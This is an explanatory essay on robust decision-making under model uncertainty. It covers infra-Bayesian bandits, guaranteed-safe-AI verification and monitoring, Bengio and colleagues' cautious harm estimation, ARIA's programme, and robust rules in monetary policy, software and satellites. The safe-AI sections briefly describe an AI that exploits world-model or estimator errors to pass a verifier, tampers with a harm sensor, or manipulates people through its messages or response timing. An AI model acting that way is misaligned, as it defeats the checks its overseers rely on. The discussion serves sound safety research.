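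Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of two routes each day and earns 1 if it arrives on time. It considers two hypotheses about its chance of arriving on time:

| Hypothesis | Route A | Route B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 60% to 90% | 50% to 70% | 0.6, from route A |
| h₂ | 30% to 90% | 50% to 70% | 0.5, from route B |

If h₂ is true but the adversary keeps route A at 60%, the robot may never find out which hypothesis is right. It doesn't need to, because taking route A earns more than the value of h₂. It has to switch only if route A gets worse.

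Agnostic learning is the usual way to do without realizability. It assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy on a list. But Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret in the bandit version grows with the square root of the number of policies, which makes that version hopeless for very long lists. Robust bandits assume more about the environment and set a lower target for the learner.

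For a large class of these games, Kosoy's thesis gave an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to about a tenth. No algorithm can beat this rate in general, because the class includes ordinary bandit problems, for which √T is the best possible.

### Learning in a reasonable time

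The thesis didn't show that a computer could run its algorithm quickly. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a polynomial-time algorithm for a linear case. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, which can have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. (A technical condition rules out equations whose solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes.)

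The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner considers few bad outcomes and tends to overestimate what each arm guarantees. It plays the arm with the best apparent guarantee for a while. If the average outcome stays inside the ellipsoid, the arm is earning about as much as its apparent guarantee, and the learner loses little. Otherwise, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include the average. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many.

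In the simplest version, the learner plays each arm for a fixed block of n rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is n + T/√n, and the best choice of n makes this about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds. A better version ends a block as soon as the learner has enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, which reduces the regret to √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

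In some slightly more general games, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. One such game replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when each outcome belongs to one of several categories, such as on time, late or crashed. Another confines the arms to a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. If there are only a few separate arms, like the robot's two routes, a standard algorithm is fast enough.

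### What the guarantee still requires

Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't remove it. The true environment no longer has to be one of the hypotheses, but it has to lie inside the credal set of at least one of them, which is the coverage condition again. In the linear game, if the real relation between arms and outcomes is curved, the hypotheses may all fail to cover it, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Adding a hypothesis that allows anything to happen would guarantee coverage, but the value of that hypothesis is the reward the agent can secure in the worst possible world, which is usually nothing.

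Even when a hypothesis covers the environment, the agent is guaranteed only about V* per round. Suppose h₂ is true and route A is on time 90% of the time. A robot that took route B every day and arrived on time half the time would have no regret, although it could have done much better by taking route A. A more precise hypothesis can raise the guarantee. If several hypotheses cover the environment, the bound holds for each of them, so the highest of their values sets the guarantee.

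Bandit problems also leave out irreversible mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible first moves. In one environment, the first leads to the best possible rewards forever and the second to the worst, while in another environment the reverse is true. No learner can do well in both environments, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve this problem. The same post called the general guarantees proved by 2023 "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy have since proved regret bounds for a wider class of problems, including simple ones in which actions have lasting effects, but they did not give a fast algorithm.

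### Objections from readers

Many readers find the theory very hard to follow. One named the 2020 posts as a favourite piece of that year's research "without actually understanding it". The notation in those posts is obsolete, so Diffractor and Vanessa now direct newcomers to a later series by Brittany Gelb instead.

Others worry that the worst-case rule is too cautious. In one discussion, a reader asked about a gambler who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. The reply was that if the gambler gives the meteor hypothesis a 5% probability, and death makes every action equally worthless, the hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. Another reader pointed out that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would still be worth something.

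Suppose gambling earns 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye earns 2 without a meteor and 1 with one. A gambler who has no estimate of the meteor's probability compares only the worst cases, 0 and 1, and says goodbye. If the gambler gives the meteor a 5% probability, gambling is worth 9.5 on average and saying goodbye 1.95, so the gambler keeps gambling. Kosoy's broader defence is that the agent assumes the worst only about things it can't learn.

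This answer seems right, but someone again has to choose a probability, as with the robot model in which low sun blinds the camera. The exact value matters less if the agent can learn from experience which hypothesis is right, but that isn't possible with fatal meteors.

A third objection is that the theory is far from working AI systems. One reader noted that it still relies on physically impossible steps, such as calculations over every possible hypothesis. Another doubted that real systems would resemble infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for the theory to be useful. Kosoy expects real systems to be approximations at best, but thinks the ideal will still help people understand them. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm avoids the impossible calculations, but only in a game where the agent's actions don't affect the next round.

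## How do proposals for guaranteed safe AI treat uncertainty about the world model?

Some researchers want developers to prove that advanced AI systems are safe, much as engineers prove that a control loop is stable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

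The verifier can check an AI's output without analyzing how the AI works. If a neural network proposes a schedule for a power grid, for example, the verifier only has to prove that the schedule wouldn't overload any line in the world model before the schedule can be used on the grid.

The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and the choice can change whether a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the robot at the junction to have less than a 10% chance of an eventual collision. The robot passes if the world model is M2 alone, where the chance is 6.3%, or a distribution that gives M1, M2 and M3 equal probability, where the average chance is 6.0%. It fails if the world model is the set of all robots within the intervals for p and q, where the highest chance is 13.0%.

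In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. An ordinary probabilistic model returns a set with one member, and a more cautious one might return a credal set. A world model defined this way is much like a rectangular robust MDP, so it doesn't capture links between states unless the modeller includes their shared cause, such as the wind, in the state.

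### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that scientists have made |
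| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is a class proof in which the class contains every possible world. It certainly has coverage, but few useful properties are true in all those worlds. An engineer might prove that a program sorts any list correctly whatever happens outside the computer, but nobody could prove that a robot never hurts anyone in any possible world, because in some worlds even standing still is dangerous.

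At level 4, the proof also shows that the class covers the real system. A sound abstraction leaves out detail but permits everything that the underlying physics permits. For example, a model might specify only that the water in a tank falls by 1 to 2 cm a minute. If someone has proved from physics that the water can't fall faster or slower, the real tank is in the class, as long as the physics is right. Dalrymple and colleagues also place engineers' handwritten models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because an engineer's equations are usually approximations that nobody has formally derived from physics.

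An ensemble of models written by scientists fits best at level 3, if experts have audited every model in it. Level 2 instead uses such an ensemble to test a much larger class of models. If a learned generator gives almost no probability to a well-established model of epidemics, it has probably learned something wrong. But passing this test gives little evidence about the models that no scientist has written.

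The scale mainly measures how well people can check a world model, not how many possibilities the model covers. For example, an expert could audit a single model that is precise but wrong, and a black box could produce very cautious intervals. One system can also use models at different levels of the scale, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

### People as a set of behaviours

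Many world models must include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an accurate, easily inspected model of human behaviour, and note that an accurate one would be a form of artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving the verifier a set of permitted behaviours for each person instead of a prediction. The AI must then meet the specification whichever of those behaviours people choose.

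Suppose a self-driving car approaches someone standing 3 metres from its path, and the specification says that the car must be able to stop before the person could get there. Braking slows the car by 6 metres per second each second. If the model's set of possible movements includes every way of walking at up to 2 metres per second, the person needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach the path, so the car can travel at up to 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. If the set also includes running at 6 metres per second, the limit drops to 11 km/h. There is no need to predict whether the person will cross, but someone has to decide how fast people can move, and a wider set of movements lowers the car's speed limit.

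It is much harder to define a safe set of responses to an AI that might manipulate people. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier could limit what the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification, it can only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. One reader took this to mean that people are safe from manipulation by messages below a certain number of bits, but pointed out that nobody knows this number and that the AI's response time could carry extra information.

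### How errors in the world model add up

Even a cautious world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps according to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

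| Chance of an error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The real chance of staying safe may be much higher than 37%, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the bound also depends on how the errors are related. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the chance of an error is at most ε at each step even when the model has been right at every earlier step. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 steps, chosen at random, goes wrong in every run. Each step still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, but no run is free of errors, so there is no guarantee of safety. At the other extreme, a hidden flaw might make every step wrong. If the chance of that flaw is 1 in 1,000, a run has a 99.9% chance of being free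 of errors.

Engineers could estimate ε by running the world model alongside the real system and counting how often something happens that the model doesn't permit. If the steps are independent and no such event occurs in about 300,000 of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that ε is at most 1 in 100,000, which is enough for a 99% bound over 1,000 steps. It is harder to detect when the model gives the wrong probability for an event it does permit, since no single outcome reveals the error.

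The test also has to cover the situations the AI will bring about. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find plans that exploit errors in the world model, just as language models learn to exploit errors in reward models. An ε measured during ordinary operation would then be too low.

The confidence level of a statistical method is a different quantity from ε. If engineers are 99% confident that their intervals contain the true probabilities, that 1% chance of error applies once, to the whole model. Correct intervals stay correct however many steps the robot takes, provided the system doesn't change. But a power failure that the model leaves out could happen at any step, so that risk grows with the number of steps.

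Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI run for a limited time and then either verifying it again or switching to a safe mode. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the bound for a run of ten steps is 99.0%. But a hundred such runs in a row bring the bound back to 37%, unless something detects errors before they cause harm. The framework therefore includes a monitor that compares the world model with incoming observations, and a backup controller that takes over if the two don't match.

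Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only the next few steps, to make sure a backup controller could still return the system to safety. This makes each proof easier, but engineers also need a world model to prove that the backup controller works.

### Listening to the most worried theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to decide which models of the world to take into account. It assumes that one unknown model in a set is right. A majority vote among the models could approve a harmful action even if the right model predicts the harm. Always relying on the most pessimistic model would never underestimate the danger, but it might rule out every action. The paper therefore relies on the most pessimistic model that is still plausible given the data.

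Their method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which adds up its own probability and those of all the theories above it. Here is an invented example:

| Theory | Probability | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
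|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

If α is 5%, theories A, B and C stay, and the cautious rule gives a 20% chance of harm. A Bayesian average over all four theories gives 3.4%. If the developers allow actions with a risk of up to 5%, they would allow this one using the average but reject it using the cautious rule.

Bengio and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for this rule, given a small chosen probability of error δ. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set and the estimate is never below the true chance of harm.

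The proof uses 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't increase on average, so its chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory's probability therefore stays above δ times its prior, and so above α, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the running total can't exceed 1, the true theory's share of it is also above α. The observations don't have to be independent, but if they are, a simpler rule can use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that rule never underestimates the harm, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes.

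The main difficulty is choosing α, because the choice depends on the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. If δ is 5% and the true theory's prior is 10%, α has to be below 0.5%. Theory D then stays in the set, and the estimated chance of harm rises to 90%.

If the true theory isn't on the list, no α is small enough to include it. The requirement that the list contain the true theory is the coverage condition in Bayesian form, and infra-Bayesianism tries to weaken it. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the probabilities still settle on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. But a theory can be close by that measure and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because rare events hardly affect it.

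One test of the method used a game with ten actions. Each action gives a random reward, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent considers 1,024 possible reward rules equally likely, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001. When α was close to zero, the safety check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a Bayesian average, sometimes a little better or worse. Even a check that used the true rule often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with a 10% risk, because 25 such actions in a row lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

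The cautious rule may be more useful when an AI could tamper with the evidence of harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until the sensor first fails. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the rule rejects an action that would disable the sensor, even though the second theory predicts no recorded harm.

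A practical system would have too many theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the probabilities. They consider the networks' errors an open problem, because the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit them.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge may be spread across a neural network that nobody can interpret, and a verifier needs a model explicit enough to prove things about. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is partly true, although bugs in verified software have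 come from assumptions that nobody wrote down.

The critic Andrew Dickson pointed out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance lander covered its software, not the landing on Mars. Ammann answers that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it permits everything the real system might do. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature.

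Her example is a check on whether a virus can infect people, which would look for any viral protein that could help the virus enter a human cell. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it is beyond current capabilities. This approach doesn't require an exact model, but engineers still need a reason to believe that the model permits everything that could happen.

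Another critic argued in an online discussion that cautious sets add little unless the world model can already distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose an AI writes a thousand programs, and one of them contains a hidden, exploitable flaw. If the world model can't detect the flaw, a cautious set contains, for each program, a model in which that program is the flawed one, so the verifier rejects all thousand. A verifier that uses a Bayesian average gives each program a 0.1% chance of being flawed and may accept them all, including the dangerous one. For the verifier to approve only the safe programs, the world model would have to detect flaws almost as well as the AI does.

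A defender replied that the world model only has to predict what matters for the specification. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. The critic answered that conventional tools can already handle such cases, and that harm in less controlled settings can arise in so many ways that predicting it is about as hard as predicting everything else.

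The defender's best example lies between these extremes. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a new drug is toxic, even if the AI that designed the drug knew much that the model left out. But nobody has such a model yet, so the example doesn't show how often such intermediate cases occur.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called the proposal "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post and asked for a demonstration. He complained that advocates limit it to well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann had already conceded in the post that the approach isn't promising for chatbots or well suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She argued that it could still protect power grids, supply chains and software,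 and so limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and a monitor can reveal some of the model's errors.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifier.

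In November 2025, the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for building models and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

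In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann calls for a modelling language that can host "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty". Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability. A model of a power grid might give tomorrow's wind a probability distribution but represent an attacker's choices as a set of possible actions with no probabilities assigned. The thesis also lists imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system that the programme aims to cover as it expands.

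Its first applications are simpler in this respect. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software or hardware and others to attack it. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and other infrastructure. In an earlier US defence programme called HACMS, verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people on board.

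A firewall is a good subject for a class proof because the proof can cover every message an attacker might send, without a model of who the attacker is or what they want. For the software alone, such a proof is close to level 5. A successful demonstration would show that AI can help produce larger proofs of this kind with less effort, but would be only weak evidence that anyone can build a sound world model of a power grid or a hospital.

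## What happened when both approaches were applied to the same problem?

Economists have used both approaches to study how a central bank should set interest rates when nobody knows which model of the economy is right. Some looked for a rule that works in several rival models, and others looked for a rule that is safe across a set of models built around a single model. The two groups arrived at very different rules.

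### Interest rates in rival models

A central bank raises its interest rate to slow spending and lowers it to encourage spending. A simple rule for doing this is

i = ρi₋₁ + (1 − ρ)π + απ + βy.

Here i is this quarter's interest rate, i₋₁ is last quarter's, and π is average inflation over the past year. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. All are differences from their normal or target levels. The bank responds only to present conditions if ρ is 0, and changes the rate gradually if ρ is close to 1.

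In 1999, Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested such rules in four models of the US economy and found that rules with ρ equal to 1 did well in all of them. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (2003), they added a fifth model and let the bank respond to forecasts. They calculated the best rule in each model for each of four sets of priorities, and ρ was at least 0.96 in 19 of the 20 rules.

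Levin and colleagues also tested ten forecast-based rules that other researchers had proposed or estimated. In at least one model, eight of them allowed inflation to jump only because people expected it to. All five rules that relied on forecasts two or more years ahead had this fault in at least two models.

However, all five models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people understand the economy and the bank's rule as well as the modeller does. This assumption favours gradual rules, because spending depends largely on long-term interest rates, which depend on the short-term rates people expect. If people know that the bank moves gradually, they take a small rise as a sign of more to come, and long-term rates go up immediately. The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the 1999 results might reflect how similar the models were.

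In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) therefore compared three less similar models. One is forward-looking, with rational expectations and no built-in delays. Another also has rational expectations, but spending and inflation respond slowly. In the third, a backward-looking model by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, people expect inflation to follow its recent path, and the central bank's future plans have no effect.

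The researchers measured a rule's loss by adding up the variances of inflation and the output gap and half the variance of changes in the interest rate. This table shows how far each rule's loss exceeded the lowest achievable loss in each model:

| Rule designed for | ρ | α | β | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
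| Mixed model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Lowest average loss | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For scale, the actual loss in the United States was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

The instability comes from ρ. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and the interest rate is 2 points above normal when inflation and output return to their targets. The rule then sets the rate 3 points above normal the next quarter and 4.5 points above the quarter after, and keeps raising it until inflation or output falls far enough to bring it down. People in a forward-looking model foresee this and adjust at once, so the rate never has to climb so far, but nobody in the backward-looking model foresees it, and the economy swings further each time.

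Levin and Williams found that the rule with the lowest average loss was a good compromise whenever the bank gave weight to output, with an average loss at most 24% above the best achievable. Letting the rule respond to three more quantities hardly helped, because details that suit one model don't suit the others. But if the bank cared only about inflation and steady interest rates, the average loss was 57% to 75% above the best. The two models with rational expectations then required almost no response to the output gap, while the backward-looking model required a strong one, because in that model the bank can affect inflation only through output.

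Compared with the average-loss rule, the worst-case rule lowers the highest loss in any model only slightly, from 22.5 to 21.5, but raises the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. It is tuned mainly to the mixed model because losses there are high under any rule. To one decimal place, its coefficients are the same as those of the rule designed for the mixed model alone, which produces a loss of 77.3 in the backward-looking model, so a small change in the coefficients can greatly increase the loss.

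Levin and Williams then tried their compromise rules in five models they hadn't used to design the rules. When output mattered, the losses were 3% to 68% above the lowest achievable, which they considered reasonable but not stellar. This is some evidence that the agreement extends beyond the original three models. But all five new models were at least partly forward-looking, and four came from the earlier studies.

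### Safety around one model

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, started from the backward-looking model alone and put uncertainty sets around it. They considered only rules without last quarter's interest rate, of the form i = gπ + hy. The best values of g and h depended on what they allowed to be wrong:

| What may be wrong | g (inflation) | h (output gap) |
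|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| The model and outside shocks, in any combination | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Any coefficient, varying over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Only the links between the two equations, varying over time | 3.0 | 1.7 |

An extra point of inflation therefore raises the interest rate by 2.7 to 6.4 points. Onatski and Stock say the responses are strong because they guard against the worst case, in which inflation is running out of control and interest rates have little effect on it.

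The last two rows give the rules that keep the economy stable over the largest possible sets. If any coefficient may vary over time, the largest set allows errors of only about 0.8 standard errors. An ordinary estimate is off by more than this about 42% of the time, so even the safest rule leaves many plausible errors uncovered. If the errors stay constant, the limit rises to 1.8 standard errors. For most of the sets, the researchers could calculate which rules keep the economy stable, but not which rule performs best.

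Robust rules need not be more aggressive. In a simpler model where only the effect of output on inflation is uncertain, Onatski and Stock proved that every rule that is optimal without uncertainty is already as robust as possible. Such a rule fails only when the error could be as large as the effect itself, because output might then have no effect on inflation, and no interest-rate rule could control inflation.

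Levin and Williams objected that rules without last quarter's interest rate do badly in models with rational expectations. The best such rule for the backward-looking model has g at 2.7 and h at 1.6. Its loss is 58% above the best achievable in the forward-looking model and 37% above the best achievable in the mixed model. Those results are poor but not disastrous, and Levin and Williams did not test the more aggressive robust rules.

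In their other, more damaging example, the economist Marc Giannoni had built an uncertainty set around the forward-looking model, using the standard errors of its estimated parameters. His robust rules were even more gradual than the best rule without uncertainty. Rules this gradual destabilize the backward-looking model, which his set did not include even though it contained infinitely many models.

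### The shape of the set

A rule can also fail because of small errors in the model it was designed for. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, designed a rule for the backward-looking model that guards against errors of any form, up to a limit on their total size. They then re-estimated the model with a few extra delayed effects. Their rule made the economy unstable for some coefficients inside the 20% confidence region, a small area around the best estimates. A much milder rule, with g at 1.5 and h at 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout at least the 60% region.

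In the original model, a one-point rise in the real interest rate lowers output by 0.10% in the next quarter. In the model that the rule destabilized, it lowers output by 0.51% and then raises it by 0.41% a quarter later. The two direct effects still add up to −0.10%, but the initial one is about five times as strong as in the original model, so a central bank that responds aggressively overcorrects.

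The original set didn't guard against this because it treated errors as outside shocks, whose size doesn't depend on what the bank does. In reality, an error about the power of interest rates matters more if the bank changes them more. (The researchers gave the bank unusually late information to make the example sharper, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.)

Onatski and Williams then tried to measure the uncertainty from data. In one version, they put a range around each part of the model's error and let the parts vary separately. They admit that ignoring the links between the parts may have greatly enlarged the set of possible models. With these ranges, every rule they considered could leave the economy unstable. When they assumed that instability was unlikely, the worst-case rule was close to the rule that would be best without uncertainty.

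The most damaging errors were very slow changes. In the backward-looking model, inflation does not tend to return to its target by itself, so a small, lasting error can eventually produce very high inflation. The robust rules became less aggressive when the researchers considered only errors that play out over 6 to 32 quarters, the usual length of a business cycle. They justify this restriction by saying that the model was never meant to describe the long run. That is reasonable, but it makes the recommendation depend partly on their judgement about which errors to ignore.

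### Software with many options

A program with 20 on-off options can have 1,048,576 variants. Testing every member of this class separately would take too long, so engineers usually test a sample.

A small sample of variants can cover every fault that depends on only two options. With three options, engineers can test one variant with all of them off and three variants, each with a different pair on. These four tests include every combination of settings for every pair of options. For 20 options, eight well-chosen variants are enough to do the same.

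But the four tests miss a fault that occurs only when A, B and C are all on. Ten variants chosen at random from the million would miss it 26% of the time. If a fault needs ten particular settings, ten random variants would miss it 99% of the time.

In 2016, Flávio Medeiros and colleagues tested ten sampling methods on 135 known faults, and larger samples generally revealed more of them. A test like this can't count undiscovered faults.

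Whole-family analysis examines the code for all the variants together. Suppose one line calls a function when A and B are on, but the program includes that function only when C is off. The analyser records both conditions and checks whether any permitted variant calls the function without including it. This happens when A, B and C are all on, so one calculation finds the fault in all 131,072 variants that have it.

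The method takes more work to set up, because ordinary tools read one variant at a time. The question about permitted variants is also NP-complete in general, although modern solvers often answer it quickly. The method works best for faults that are visible in the code, such as a missing function, whereas a test can also show that a variant is too slow. If the developers forget to record that A and B can't be on together, the analyser may report faults in variants that nobody can build.

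### A satellite with flexible panels

Spacecraft engineers often test a controller by running many simulations with randomly chosen masses, vibration frequencies and other properties. They can instead use μ-analysis to look for the worst combination and calculate an upper bound on how bad it could be.

In *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023), Sanfedino, Alazard and colleagues designed a controller for a simulated satellite with two flexible solar panels. The satellite's mass, three moments of inertia and three vibration frequencies could each differ from their expected values by up to 20%, and the panels could be at any angle. One requirement was that the control loop amplify certain disturbances by a factor of at most 1.5, which ensures a comfortable margin of stability.

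The design software searched for bad combinations and reported that the controller met every requirement. μ-analysis then found a combination with an amplification of 1.5004. The search had missed a real violation, but the amplification exceeded the limit by less than 0.03%, so the violation would hardly matter in practice.

Sanfedino and colleagues argue that random simulations can miss such cases too, but they ran none. Their results suggest why this could happen. In the worst cases two programs found, two moments of inertia were at or near their minimum and two vibration frequencies were at their maximum. If every value in a range is equally likely, a random draw would put each of the four in the tenth of its range nearest that extreme once in 10,000 tries.

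A probabilistic form of μ-analysis also showed that, at the worst-case frequencies, at most 0.5% of satellites would violate the limit on any one axis. A hundred random simulations would therefore have at least a 61% chance of finding no violation on a given axis. An engineer could treat this as a dangerous gap in the simulations or as a sign that the violation is rare as well as tiny.

The upper bounds were a bigger problem. Another requirement limited how far the satellite could point away from its target. μ-analysis showed that the worst error was between 99.99% and 120.92% of the limit, so it could neither prove that the controller passed nor find a case in which it failed.

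For the stability requirement, neither program could calculate an upper bound when the panels could take any angle. The researchers therefore fixed the panels at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, and analysed the other uncertainties at each one, which took one program about 7 minutes and the other about 48. This analysis covers infinitely many satellites at each of the 72 angles, but none at the angles in between. They later looked for violations at 1,001 angles and got much the same result, which is reassuring but does not prove it for every angle.

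Simulations can also test the model that μ-analysis relies on. In *Modeling, robust control synthesis and worst-case analysis for an on-orbit servicing mission*, Rodrigues, Preda and colleagues (2022) studied a spacecraft that catches another with a robotic arm. They compared their linear model with a nonlinear physics simulator before using μ-analysis. Random draws from the linear model couldn't have tested the assumption of linearity.

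### Differences that recur

In all three fields, researchers had to ask a narrower question to cover a whole class. Onatski and Stock mostly had to settle for stability. Whole-family analysis works best for faults visible in the code. Sanfedino and colleagues knew of no tool that could guarantee their limit on how much sensor noise disturbs the controls. People who test a few models can measure almost anything they can simulate, but they may never try the combination that fails.

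The fields differ mainly in coverage. In software, the developers' list of options defines the class, so they know which variants it contains. The satellite's designers broadly agree on the physics, and much of their uncertainty is about numbers they can measure. Economists disagree about the equations themselves, which is why adding one very different model taught them more than analysing infinitely many similar ones. People may also change their behaviour when they learn which rule the central bank has chosen, a difficulty that satellite designers don't face.
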